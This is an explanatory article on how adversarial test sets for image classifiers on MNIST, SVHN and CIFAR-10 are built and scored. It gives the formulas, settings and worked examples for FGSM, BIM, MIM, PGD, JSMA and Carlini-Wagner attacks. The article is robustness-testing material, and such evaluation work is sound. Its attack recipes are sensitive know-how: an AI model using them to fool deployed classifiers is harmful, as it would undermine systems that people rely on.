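# How adversarial test sets for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 are generated and used

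## What an adversarial test set is

An adversarial test set consists of ordinary test images that testers have altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, mislabels them. A person would still give each altered image its original label. Testers run the classifier on the altered images, alone or together with unaltered ones, to find errors that an ordinary test would miss. Much of the research uses MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, three public datasets of small images.

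An ordinary test estimates how often a classifier errs on typical images, but it is poor at finding rare errors. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is far more likely to find one, and if a strong search finds none, that is some evidence that a failure won't occur by chance either.

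The original test set, S0, contains the unaltered test images that come with a dataset. An attack is a procedure that searches for a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Running one or more attacks on S0 against one model produces an adversarial set, and adding that set to S0 gives an augmented test set. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the change to any one image. "Budget" can also refer to how many altered images to add, which is expressed as the set-size ratio, the number of adversarial examples divided by the number of images in S0. Adding 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 test images of MNIST gives a ratio of 1, whatever the value of ε.

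### From pixels to a label

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use one number per pixel for a greyscale picture and three (red, green and blue) for a colour picture, each from 0 to 1. A neural network turns this list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Testers read these numbers as probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the picture gets the first label.

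Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In the example, it is about 0.42 if the first class is correct and about 2.3 if the third is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes while the others stay fixed. During training, engineers compute these slopes for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and change the weights to reduce the loss.

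Many attacks hold the model's weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Thousands of small changes made in those directions, each too faint to notice, can then change the logits a lot because their effects add up.

### Adversarial examples and their seeds

For a natural image x with true label y, Carlini and colleagues count x′ as a valid adversarial example when it is within distance ε of x and the model misclassifies it. Testers assume that a change within this limit leaves the true class unchanged, so they label x′ as y without having a person check it. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, such as making the model classify a 7 as a 1.

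Definitions differ in how they treat the starting image, or seed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) requires that an alteration δ to the seed x change the model's answer, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack, require that the answer differ from the true label. The two conditions agree when the model labels the seed correctly. When it does not, an alteration that corrects the mistake would meet the first condition, and the untouched image would meet the second.

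Many testers use as seeds only the images that the model already labels correctly. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) did this in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, since an adversary would have no reason to alter an image that the model already mislabels. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead made 10,000 altered images from the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Their model labelled 82.27% of the originals correctly, so it already mislabelled about 1,770 of the seeds before any attack. A reader comparing two adversarial sets needs to know which convention each one follows.

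### The three datasets

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Channels | Pixel values per image | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 1 | 784 | 10 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | 32 × 32 | 3 | 3,072 | 10 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3 | 3,072 | 10 | 10,000 |

SVHN stands for Street View House Numbers, and its figures come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. None of the three datasets began as a robustness test. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed CIFAR-10 to evaluate deep generative models, networks that learn to produce images, and it later became a standard benchmark for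 classification.

The amount of computation that attacks need largely explains why testing research settled on these datasets. An attack of fifty steps on 10,000 images needs half a million gradient computations, and a tester has to repeat them for every attack and every model. In *DeepGauge*, a study of how thoroughly test images exercise a network, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) were able to attack the whole MNIST test set. They also tried ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, but the computation involved led them to cut 50,000 test images to a sample of 5,000, and one of their four attacks would not run at all. Each ImageNet image was 224 × 224 pixels in three channels, which is 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Kim and colleagues also studied two self-driving models that work on road-camera images, but they ran their adversarial attacks only on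 MNIST and CIFAR-10, for which machines with ordinary desktop processors were enough.

The pattern extends beyond these two studies. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 144 papers and found that most of those with experiments used only one or two datasets. They suggest cost as one reason. Habit probably played a part too. Croce and colleagues report that researchers commonly test new attacks on the same two publicly available defended models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they suspect that some attacks had overfit to those models.

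### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation budget has no meaning until the tester chooses how to measure distance. Three measures, or norms, are the most common. An alteration might, for example, change three pixel values by +0.1, +0.2 and −0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and leave the rest unchanged.

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value: here 0.2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squares: here √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
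- The L0 norm is the number of pixel values changed: here 3.

Each norm rules out a different kind of alteration. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of only about 0.031, but an L2 norm of about 1.74 and the largest possible L0 norm. Switching ten values from black to white gives an L0 norm of only 10, but the largest possible L∞ norm, 1. L2 and L∞ norms also depend on the scale of the values. On the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, the same black-to-white switch has an L∞ norm of 255. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count L0 by whole pixels, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel counts as one change, whereas counting each value separately gives three.

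### Measuring errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. If a model gets 9,500 of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 95%.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified seed images for which an attack produces an error. If an attack produces errors for 4,000 of 9,500 such images, its success rate is about 42%.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly under every attack tried within a stated perturbation budget. Suppose a model labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, and these are the seeds for two attacks. The first attack succeeds on 4,000 seeds and the second on 3,000, including 2,500 that the first also broke. Together they break 4,500 seeds, which leaves 5,000 and a robust accuracy of 50%. Reporting only the more damaging attack would have given 55%. Carlini and colleagues therefore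 ask testers to compare attacks example by example instead of averaging each one over the dataset.

In the strict definition that Croce and colleagues give, robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Computing this exactly is intractable in general. Attacks yield an upper bound, which a better attack can lower, so a measured robust accuracy of 50% means that at most half the images are safe.

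Models built to withstand attack still have a wide gap between clean and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled RobustBench's results for 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 8/255. On average, their clean accuracy was 87.49% and their robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

Adversarial sets often include failed attempts. Feinman and colleagues kept one altered image per seed for each attack, and their CIFAR-10 model still correctly labeled 7.03% of the images from the simplest attack. The model had labeled every seed correctly before the attack, so the attack's success rate was 92.97%. Strictly, only the images that caused errors are adversarial examples, though papers commonly apply the name to the whole batch.

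### Why each model gets its own set

Computing the slopes for the pixel values requires the network's weights, so the attacker needs white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may see only the output probabilities, or only the final label, perhaps for a limited number of queries. White-box access is the natural setting for someone testing their own model. It is also the more demanding test, because Carlini and colleagues argue that a model robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker, but not necessarily the reverse.

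The 10,000 MNIST test images are the same for everyone, but an adversarial set made from them with a white-box attack depends on both the attack and the model under test. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues applied four attacks to the same MNIST test images for three small networks of one family, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, producing twelve different adversarial sets. One of their illustrations shows a handwritten 7 that a single attack altered differently for each network.

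Even the number of images can depend on the model. If seeds must be images the model classifies correctly, Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 82.6% clean accuracy, yields about 8,260 seeds, and a more accurate model yields more.

An adversarial set made for one model can be saved and run on another, and it will usually cause some errors. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network will often fool a second one with a different design and different training data. But the score then measures how well the examples transfer. Carlini and colleagues expect transferred examples to succeed less often than a white-box attack on the second model, so a reused set will tend to make that model look more robust than it is. RobustBench runs its attacks afresh on each model for its leaderboard. Testers can share the seeds, the attacks and their settings, the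 norm, ε and the pixel scale, but others also need the trained model to rebuild the same images.

### Where the usual recipes came from

One line of adversarial test sets began with research on detection. Feinman and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial images leave detectable traces inside a network, so they needed a varied set of examples. They applied four attacks, one of them in two versions, to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For comparison, they also made an equal number of images with random noise matched in size to the adversarial changes.

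Later papers reused Feinman and colleagues' suite. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) built their own detector on Feinman and colleagues' framework and kept the five settings and the three datasets. (This is Xingjun Ma, not Lei Ma of DeepGauge.) Kim and colleagues based their attack code on that of Xingjun Ma's group and on cleverhans, a public library of attacks. They used the same five settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to study "surprise", a measure of how much a network's internal response to an image differs from its responses to the training data.

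The second line of work comes from software engineering, where testers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea for neural networks to DeepXplore, a testing system from 2017, and place DeepGauge among the work that followed it. DeepGauge introduced adversarial sets to this line of work as test data likely to expose defects, and combined each one with an original test set of equal size. Its experiments covered MNIST and ImageNet, but not CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Kim and colleagues drew on both lines of work by applying DeepGauge's measures, as well as their own, to the detection suite.

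These sets now have four main uses. The most direct is measuring a model's accuracy under attack. Testers also measure coverage, a score for how much of a network's internal behaviour a test set exercises, before and after adding adversarial images. They use adversarial sets to check methods that flag suspicious inputs, or that rank unlabelled ones so that the likely errors come first. Developers also retrain models on part of an adversarial set to see whether the models then make fewer errors on adversarial images.

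## Running the standard attacks

Testers who build adversarial sets from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 mostly choose among six attacks. Four follow the sign of the gradient: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the momentum iterative method (MIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error.

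*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs, divides attacks by what the tester fixes in advance. A fixed-budget attack looks for the largest loss within a given ε, as the four sign-based attacks do. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so the tester doesn't set the size of the change. Carlini-Wagner's changes vary in size from seed to seed, and a tester who has set a limit ε must discard those that exceed it.

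### Four pixels by hand

A model small enough to work out on paper shows why the attacks produce different images. The image has four pixels, all at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, adds the results, and adds a bias of 0.1:

1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The image belongs to class A, so an attack has to lower the score by more than 0.6.

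A sign attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. The score falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4ε, and the label flips once ε exceeds 0.15.

An L2 attack uses the shortest change, which moves each pixel in proportion to its weight. The squares of the weights add up to 5.5, so each pixel moves by 0.6/5.5, or about 0.109, times its weight. This change has a length of about 0.256, compared with 0.30 for the sign attack.

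An attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels can succeed by changing only the first of the four, lowering it by just over 0.3. No other pixel would be enough on its own. The second, for example, would have to rise by 0.6, to 1.1, which is brighter than white.

| Change | Pixels at the point where the label flips | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4 |
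| Shortest L2 change | 0.28, 0.61, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.256 | 4 |
| One pixel | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |

Each change is the smallest by its own norm but larger than necessary by at least one other norm. An L∞ limit of 0.2 would allow only the sign step, and an L2 limit of 0.28 would allow only the smallest L2 change. On a real image, a sign attack leaves a faint texture throughout, an L2 attack puts most of the change where the model is most sensitive, and a few-pixel attack leaves isolated dots.

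### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where x is the seed, y its true label, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The symbol ∇ₓJ stands for the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The tester runs the seed through the model, computes the loss for the true label, and works backwards through the network to get the slopes. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope (+1, −1 or 0), and every pixel then moves by ε in that direction. The only parameter is ε, and the attack stops after the one step whether or not the label has changed.

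In the four-pixel model, suppose the logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns the score of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.646 for class A. The cross-entropy loss is then about 0.437, and its slopes for the four pixels are about −0.709, 0.354, −0.177 and 0.177. Their signs, −1, +1, −1 and +1, give the sign step in the table.

For a linear model like this one, no other change within the same L∞ limit does more damage. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told MNIST 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. By their formula, the attack moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The four-pixel model has an average weight size of 1 and needs ε = 0.15. With the same average weight size and margin, a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, would need only about 0.0002.

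A deep network is not linear, so the slopes at the seed describe the loss only near the seed. They may point the wrong way once a pixel has moved by the full ε, which is why FGSM misses some errors that attacks with more steps find.

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so the program clips them to that range. Most of the background in MNIST images is exactly 0, so a downward step there has no effect. A targeted version of the attack computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. An L2 version divides the slopes by their Euclidean length instead of taking their signs. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. In the four-pixel model, it moves along the shortest path to class B.

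The sign function is easy to leave out by mistake. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) omits it from the FGSM formula and adds ε times the raw slopes. With ε = 0.16, a correct sign step lowers the four-pixel score to −0.04 and flips the label. The formula without the sign lowers the score only to about 0.29, so the image stays in class A.

### BIM: many small steps

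Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of smaller ones:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at the altered image, so it can change direction as the loss surface curves. The clip function moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit and keeps every pixel within the valid range of pixel values.

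Kurakin and colleagues used the 0-to-255 pixel scale with α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose the rule by rough judgement, to let a pixel reach its limit without requiring too much computation. With other values, α times the number of steps must be at least ε for the attack to be able to use its full budget.

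In their formula for BIM, Feinman and colleagues use the same symbol, ε, for both the step size and the perturbation limit, and DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, repeats this. Anyone who followed the formula literally would take a full FGSM step first and lose the small steps that give BIM its advantage.

BIM also needs a stopping rule, and Feinman and colleagues used two. BIM-A checks the label after every step and stops as soon as the model makes an error. BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, set well beyond the point at which the average image first causes an error. In the four-pixel model with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.04, each step lowers the score by 0.16:

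| Step | Change to each pixel | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.44 | A |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.28 | A |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | A |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.04 | B (BIM-A stops) |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.20 | B |
| 6 and later | 0.20 | −0.20 | B (BIM-B ends here) |

BIM-A therefore gives images that sit just past the boundary between classes, while BIM-B pushes them deep into the wrong class. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, both versions reduced accuracy to 0% on MNIST and SVHN and to 0.57% on CIFAR-10. But the average L2 norm of the change rose from 2.62 with BIM-A to 5.37 with BIM-B on MNIST, from 0.83 to 6.56 on SVHN, and from 0.48 to 2.14 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a measure of the network's uncertainty rose above the seed's level for 83.4% of the BIM-A images but only 4.0% of the BIM-B images. A paper that reports just "BIM" without the version omits a detail that can decide its result.

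### MIM: steps with a memory

BIM uses only the slopes at the current image, so it can turn back and forth, or settle on a point that is only slightly worse for the model than its surroundings. Dong and colleagues added a running total of past slopes, called momentum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the attack is the same as BIM. The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. The slopes can be much larger at one step than at another, so dividing by this sum puts every step on the same scale.

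Suppose the scaled slope for one pixel is +0.4 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. BIM raises the pixel and then lowers it again. MIM with μ = 1 adds up the slopes, giving 0.4 and then 0.3, so it raises the pixel both times. In the four-pixel model the slopes never change sign, so MIM and BIM produce the same image.

MIM runs for a fixed number of steps, T, with step size α = ε/T. The steps cannot add up to more than ε, so clipping to the budget is unnecessary.

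MIM helps most when testers run the images on a model other than the one they attacked. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and tested them on a related network, Inception v4. The success rates on Inception v4 were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for BIM and 48.8% for MIM. On Inception v3 itself, BIM and MIM both succeeded every time. MIM therefore adds few errors beyond BIM's when a tester has white-box access to an undefended model, but it is a sensible choice for a test set that others will reuse on their own models.

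### PGD: random starts and restarts

The step in PGD is the same as in BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π, the projection, moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an L∞ limit, this is the clipping that BIM already does. Under an L2 limit, it shortens the whole change: a change of length 0.4 with ε = 0.3 keeps its direction, and each pixel's share shrinks by a quarter.

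PGD differs from BIM in its starting point. BIM starts from the seed itself, so it gives the same image every time. PGD first moves each pixel by a random amount within the budget, then takes its steps from there. The tester can run the attack again from other random points, and these repeat runs are called restarts. Restarts don't help against the four-pixel model, because every start leads to the same corner. On a real network, the loss has many separate peaks, and the attack may reach a different one from a different start.

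Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-255 scale, with 7 steps for training and 20 for their hardest test. They ran the attack on models that they had trained to resist it. The MNIST results show what extra steps and restarts add:

| Attack on the MNIST model | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
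| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An attack that used two thousand times as much computation as FGSM found errors on a further 6.3% of the images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

The gains shrink because PGD reaches similar losses from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues tested this by taking five images from each of the two datasets and starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each image. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better peaks than PGD does. Their data fit the conjecture, but it applies only to the loss they maximized. A model can still make errors that an attack won't find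 by maximizing that loss, so later evaluations combine several attacks, as AutoAttack does (a standard package described in the discussion of measuring robust accuracy).

With n restarts, testers count the model as correct on an image only if none of the n runs fools it, as *ME-Net* (2019) explains. That study also attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with 100 steps of 4/255. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 41.9% as the number of restarts grew, and smaller steps made the attack stronger.

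Against an undefended model, this extra effort usually finds little that simpler attacks miss. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%, and BIM cut the accuracy of Feinman and colleagues' models to almost zero. To rebuild the same PGD images later, testers need to record the random starting points or the setting that generated them.

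### JSMA: two pixels at a time

JSMA comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It is a targeted attack that keeps the number of changed pixels low, and it looks at the slopes of the class outputs instead of the slope of the loss. For MNIST this means 7,840 slopes, one for each combination of ten classes and 784 pixels. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the slope of every class output with respect to every pixel.
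2. For each pair of pixels, add up their slopes for the target class (α) and their slopes for all the other classes (β).
3. Among the pairs with α above 0 and β below 0, pick the one with the largest value of −α × β.
4. Change both pixels by θ, and drop any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search.

The α here is unrelated to the step size in BIM. The rounds end when the model outputs the target label, when no pixels remain in the search, or when the attack reaches the maximum distortion Υ, the largest percentage of pixels it may change.

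The attack selects pixels in pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In the paper's example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target class and a total slope of 0.1 for the other classes, so it fails the second condition. Another has a slope of −0.5 for the target and a total of −6 for the others, so it fails the first. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions.

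The researchers set θ to +1, which turns each chosen pixel fully white. In the four-pixel model, suppose class A's output is half the score and class B's is minus half the score. The best pair of pixels to brighten is then the second and fourth. Raising both to 1 lowers the score by 0.5 + 0.25, to −0.15, which flips the label. The change has an L2 norm of 0.71, far larger than any in the first table, because the attack can only push pixels to the extreme.

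The researchers ran the attack 90,000 times, once for each of nine targets on each of 10,000 MNIST test images, and repeated this on two further sets of 10,000 images. They set Υ to 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels. The attack reached the target label in 97.10% of cases overall, and a successful image had about 32 of its 784 pixels changed. A version that darkened pixels instead reached the target in only 64.7% of cases. Anyone who wants one JSMA image per seed has to choose a target for each seed, and the researchers found that 1 and 7 were very hard targets to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

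JSMA is rarely used on larger images because it searches over pairs. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of pixel values. Carlini and Wagner put the figure at 2³⁶, about 69 billion, for each round on the ImageNet classifier they studied. JSMA was the attack that Ma and colleagues could not run on ImageNet for DeepGauge.

### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change

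The L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack chooses the altered image that minimizes a sum of two terms:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The second measures how far the image is from being classified as the target class t. Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of t, so f is the gap between that logit and the highest of the others, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant c sets how much weight causing the error gets relative to keeping the change small.

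The attack adjusts w, a list of numbers with no upper or lower limit, rather than the pixels themselves. The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving then gives a valid pixel value between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip anything. The correct formula is therefore ½(tanh(w) + 1). Feinman and colleagues print ½(tanh(w + 1)) in one place, which would give pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, and ½tanh(w) + 1 in another, which would give values between 0.5 and 1.5.

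The four-pixel model illustrates the effect of c. The score is the gap in logits, and the target is class B. With c = 0.1, the best compromise moves the pixels only part of the way and leaves the score at 0.325, so the attack fails. Once c reaches about 0.22, the image reaches the boundary with the smallest possible change, of length 0.256. Raising c further makes no difference in a linear model. In a real network, a large c makes the search move quickly towards any error, regardless of the size of the change. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

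They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In the tests they used to choose their formula, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimization method that adjusts its own step sizes, for each value. They found that 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time. The attack can also start from several random points near the seed.

The confidence setting κ is normally 0, which stops the attack at the boundary. A higher value makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ. With κ = 0.5, the four-pixel score has to fall to −0.5, and the smallest change needed grows from 0.256 to about 0.469. BIM-A and BIM-B differ in a similar way.

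Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the worst produced changes three times the size of those produced by the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had most often suggested. Using logits also protects the attack from a numerical failure. When a network is extremely confident, its softmax outputs are so close to 0 and 1 that their slopes round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM then has no slope to follow and returns the seed unchanged, which can look like robustness. Carlini and Wagner found this in networks trained by defensive distillation, a defence that made the logits about 80 times larger. The earlier attacks they tried all failed on those networks, while their own succeeded on every image.

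Saving adversarial images can undo very small changes, because image files round each value to a whole number from 0 to 255. An FGSM change of 0.1 nearly always survives rounding, but Carlini-Wagner changes are often much smaller. The researchers therefore rounded the images before counting successes. If rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted single values until the image was misclassified again.

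### One name, several attacks

"Carlini-Wagner" refers to at least three attacks with different norms, and papers in this field use different ones. Feinman and colleagues describe an L0 version, and DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, uses an L∞ version.

The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, it calculates how much each pixel contributed to lowering f and fixes the one that contributed least at its original value. It stops when the L2 attack fails. In the four-pixel model, the contributions are about 0.44, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.03. The attack drops the third and fourth pixels, then the second, and ends with only the first pixel changed, by 0.3. For randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 56 and 58 for the logit-based version of JSMA.

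Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack penalizes every pixel change above a threshold τ. If it minimized only the largest change, a pixel just below the largest could grow while the largest shrank, and the two would trade places indefinitely. The attack starts with τ at 1, lowers it by 10% each time it brings every change below τ, and stops when it fails to do so.

The two versions produce very different images. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 norm was 2.70 for Feinman and colleagues' L0 images and 0.33 for Carlini and Wagner's L2 images with random targets. The networks also differed, but the eightfold gap is too large to treat as a minor difference in set-up. Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for another attack, PGD run on the Carlini-Wagner function f. The formula printed in DeepGauge uses the ordinary loss J in place of f.

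The names of the other attacks are also used inconsistently. Dong and colleagues call BIM "I-FGSM" and MIM "MI-FGSM". *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM without clipping and treats clipping as part of PGD, although Kurakin and colleagues' original method included it. For JSMA, Feinman and colleagues describe scoring each pixel separately and adding the two scores. Under that rule, the pair with slopes of 5 and −0.5 would score zero and never qualify. To identify the attack used in a paper, a reader needs its norm, its settings and preferably the code.

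### What each attack costs

A gradient step is one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The figures below are for one seed, with settings from the original papers.

| Attack | Norm | Settings to report | Stops | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | ε | After one step | 1 |
| BIM | L∞ | ε, α, number of steps, A or B | At the first error (A) or after a fixed number of steps (B) | 10 at ε = 8/255 |
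| MIM | L∞ | ε, T, μ | After T steps | 10 when T = 10 |
| PGD | L∞ | ε, α, number of steps, restarts | After all steps and restarts | 7 to 2,000 |
| JSMA | L0 | Target, θ, Υ | At the target label or the distortion limit, or when no pixels remain | Up to 560 on MNIST |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | Target, κ, search for c, number of steps, starts | After the search for c | Up to 200,000 |

The JSMA figure is based on 56 rounds and a separate backward pass for each of the ten classes. It leaves out comparing pixel pairs, which can take longer than computing the gradients. For 10,000 seeds, FGSM takes 10,000 gradient steps, the heaviest PGD setting takes 20 million, and a full Carlini-Wagner search takes 2 billion. Targeting all nine wrong labels for each seed would multiply the Carlini-Wagner figure by nine.

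Running times are harder to compare, because they depend on how well the program is written. Carlini and Wagner made their L2 attack between 10 and 100 times faster by running hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor. They found that their L2 and L∞ attacks were still about 10 times slower than an iterative sign attack like BIM. Under the L∞ norm, the extra computation helped little. On MNIST with random targets, both attacks succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.16 for theirs and 0.19 for the iterative one. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, their L2 attack needed an average change of 0.17, a fifth of the 0.85 needed by DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack.

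### Libraries and their differences

Few testers write these attacks from scratch. CleverHans was an early library, and Feinman and colleagues used it for FGSM and JSMA but wrote their own code for BIM and Carlini-Wagner. Foolbox supports several machine-learning frameworks, and Torchattacks is for PyTorch models. The libraries use the same names for the attacks, but implementations with the same name can differ. For example, Carlini and Wagner made CleverHans's JSMA 50 times faster with a slight modification that did not affect its accuracy.

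Cinà and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from popular libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them in more than 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Every implementation had the same query limit, with a forward pass and a backward pass each counting as one query, so a limit of 1,000 queries would allow PGD 500 steps. Limiting only the number of steps would have favoured attacks that do more computation per step.

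To score a program, they plot the model's robust accuracy as ε grows and measure the area under the curve, since a stronger attack brings accuracy down sooner and leaves less area. They compare this with an ideal attack that they assemble by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the programs found:

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the ideal attack)

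Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image. Suppose ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, the ideal area is 0.3 and a program's area is 0.45. The program's optimality is then 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. A program that always matches the ideal scores 1. The ideal is only the best of the attacks that were run, so a program that scores 1 could still miss smaller changes that would fool the model. The reported success rates also count images that the model mislabels before any attack.

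Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the code they tested. Some attacks could not complete their runs correctly. Many programs return the last image they produced, even when an earlier step had found a better one. The benchmark's wrapper keeps the best image from the whole run. A tester can do the same by saving every image the model misclassifies and keeping the one with the smallest change.

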